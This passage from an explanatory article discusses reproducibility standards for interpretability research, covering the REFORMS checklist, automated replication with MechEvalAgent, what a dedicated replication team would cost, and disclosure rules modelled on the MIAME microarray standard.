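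The REFORMS checklist, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, can help researchers prepare for such scrutiny. It has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and political science. Researchers who fill it in supply the exact data and code, details of the computing environment, instructions, and a script that reproduces all the results. They also state how they calculated uncertainty, where they expect their findings not to hold, and whether information from the test data leaked into training.

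Much of this carries over to interpretability. For example, choosing a head and measuring its effect on the same sentences is a form of leakage. An interpretability version would have to add the counterfactual inputs, the treatment of components outside the circuit, and the seeds of the SAE and the model.

### Cost, compliance and early standards

MechEvalAgent's human assessors needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human repository, mostly to run and read existing code. Zephaniah Roe (zroe1 online), who co-supervised Dhoot's project, estimated that a junior researcher could do a deeper check, establishing how solid a paper's results are, in 10 to 25 hours. Roe thought a small team could cover most important AI safety papers for about $200,000 a year. At 25 hours each, one person could check about 70 papers a year, but this leaves out computing, which can cost thousands of dollars even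 for a minimal replication, according to the replication plan.

Automation should reduce the work of rerunning experiments. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for a human repository and under half an hour for an AI agent's output. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) builds a large set of replication tasks for training AI systems. It notes that replication tends to reveal details the original paper left unspecified, which take some exploration to settle. Researchers could avoid part of that exploration by saving their settings when they first run the experiment, which takes very little effort.

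Some sceptics doubt that a dedicated replication team is needed, since important findings attract scrutiny anyway and AI companies test the methods they adopt. The replication plan's author replies that companies don't publish these tests, and that waiting until a finding is important lets others build on a mistake. The author's example is a paper on adversarial training by the research group Redwood Research, whose authors later acknowledged that parts of their write-up were misleading. This example shows that early checking can be useful, but not how often it would be worth the effort.

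Researchers can satisfy a checklist without doing careful work. The repository that was missing two sets of experiments would still have earned a "Yes" for sharing code. Lan and colleagues accept this risk and want guidelines to inform a reviewer's judgement, not serve as a test of correctness. Having someone run the code is a stronger safeguard, even if they reproduce only one randomly chosen figure. Authors wouldn't know which figure would be chosen, so they would have a reason to make every script work.

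Interpretability is a young field, and a rule adopted now could lock in a poor method. For example, if a conference had required SAEBench's TPP scores in 2025, it would have enforced a metric that a later audit advised against. Lan and colleagues agree that free exploration served the field well at the start, but think it now has enough experience to begin setting minimal standards. They would keep every guideline open to revision and advise against trusting any system of audits until people have tested it.

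Rules about disclosure carry less of this risk than rules about method. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. A similar standard for interpretability could require the prompts, the settings tried and the raw scores without prescribing a metric. If the field later abandoned the metric a paper used, other researchers could recalculate the result with a different one from the same files.
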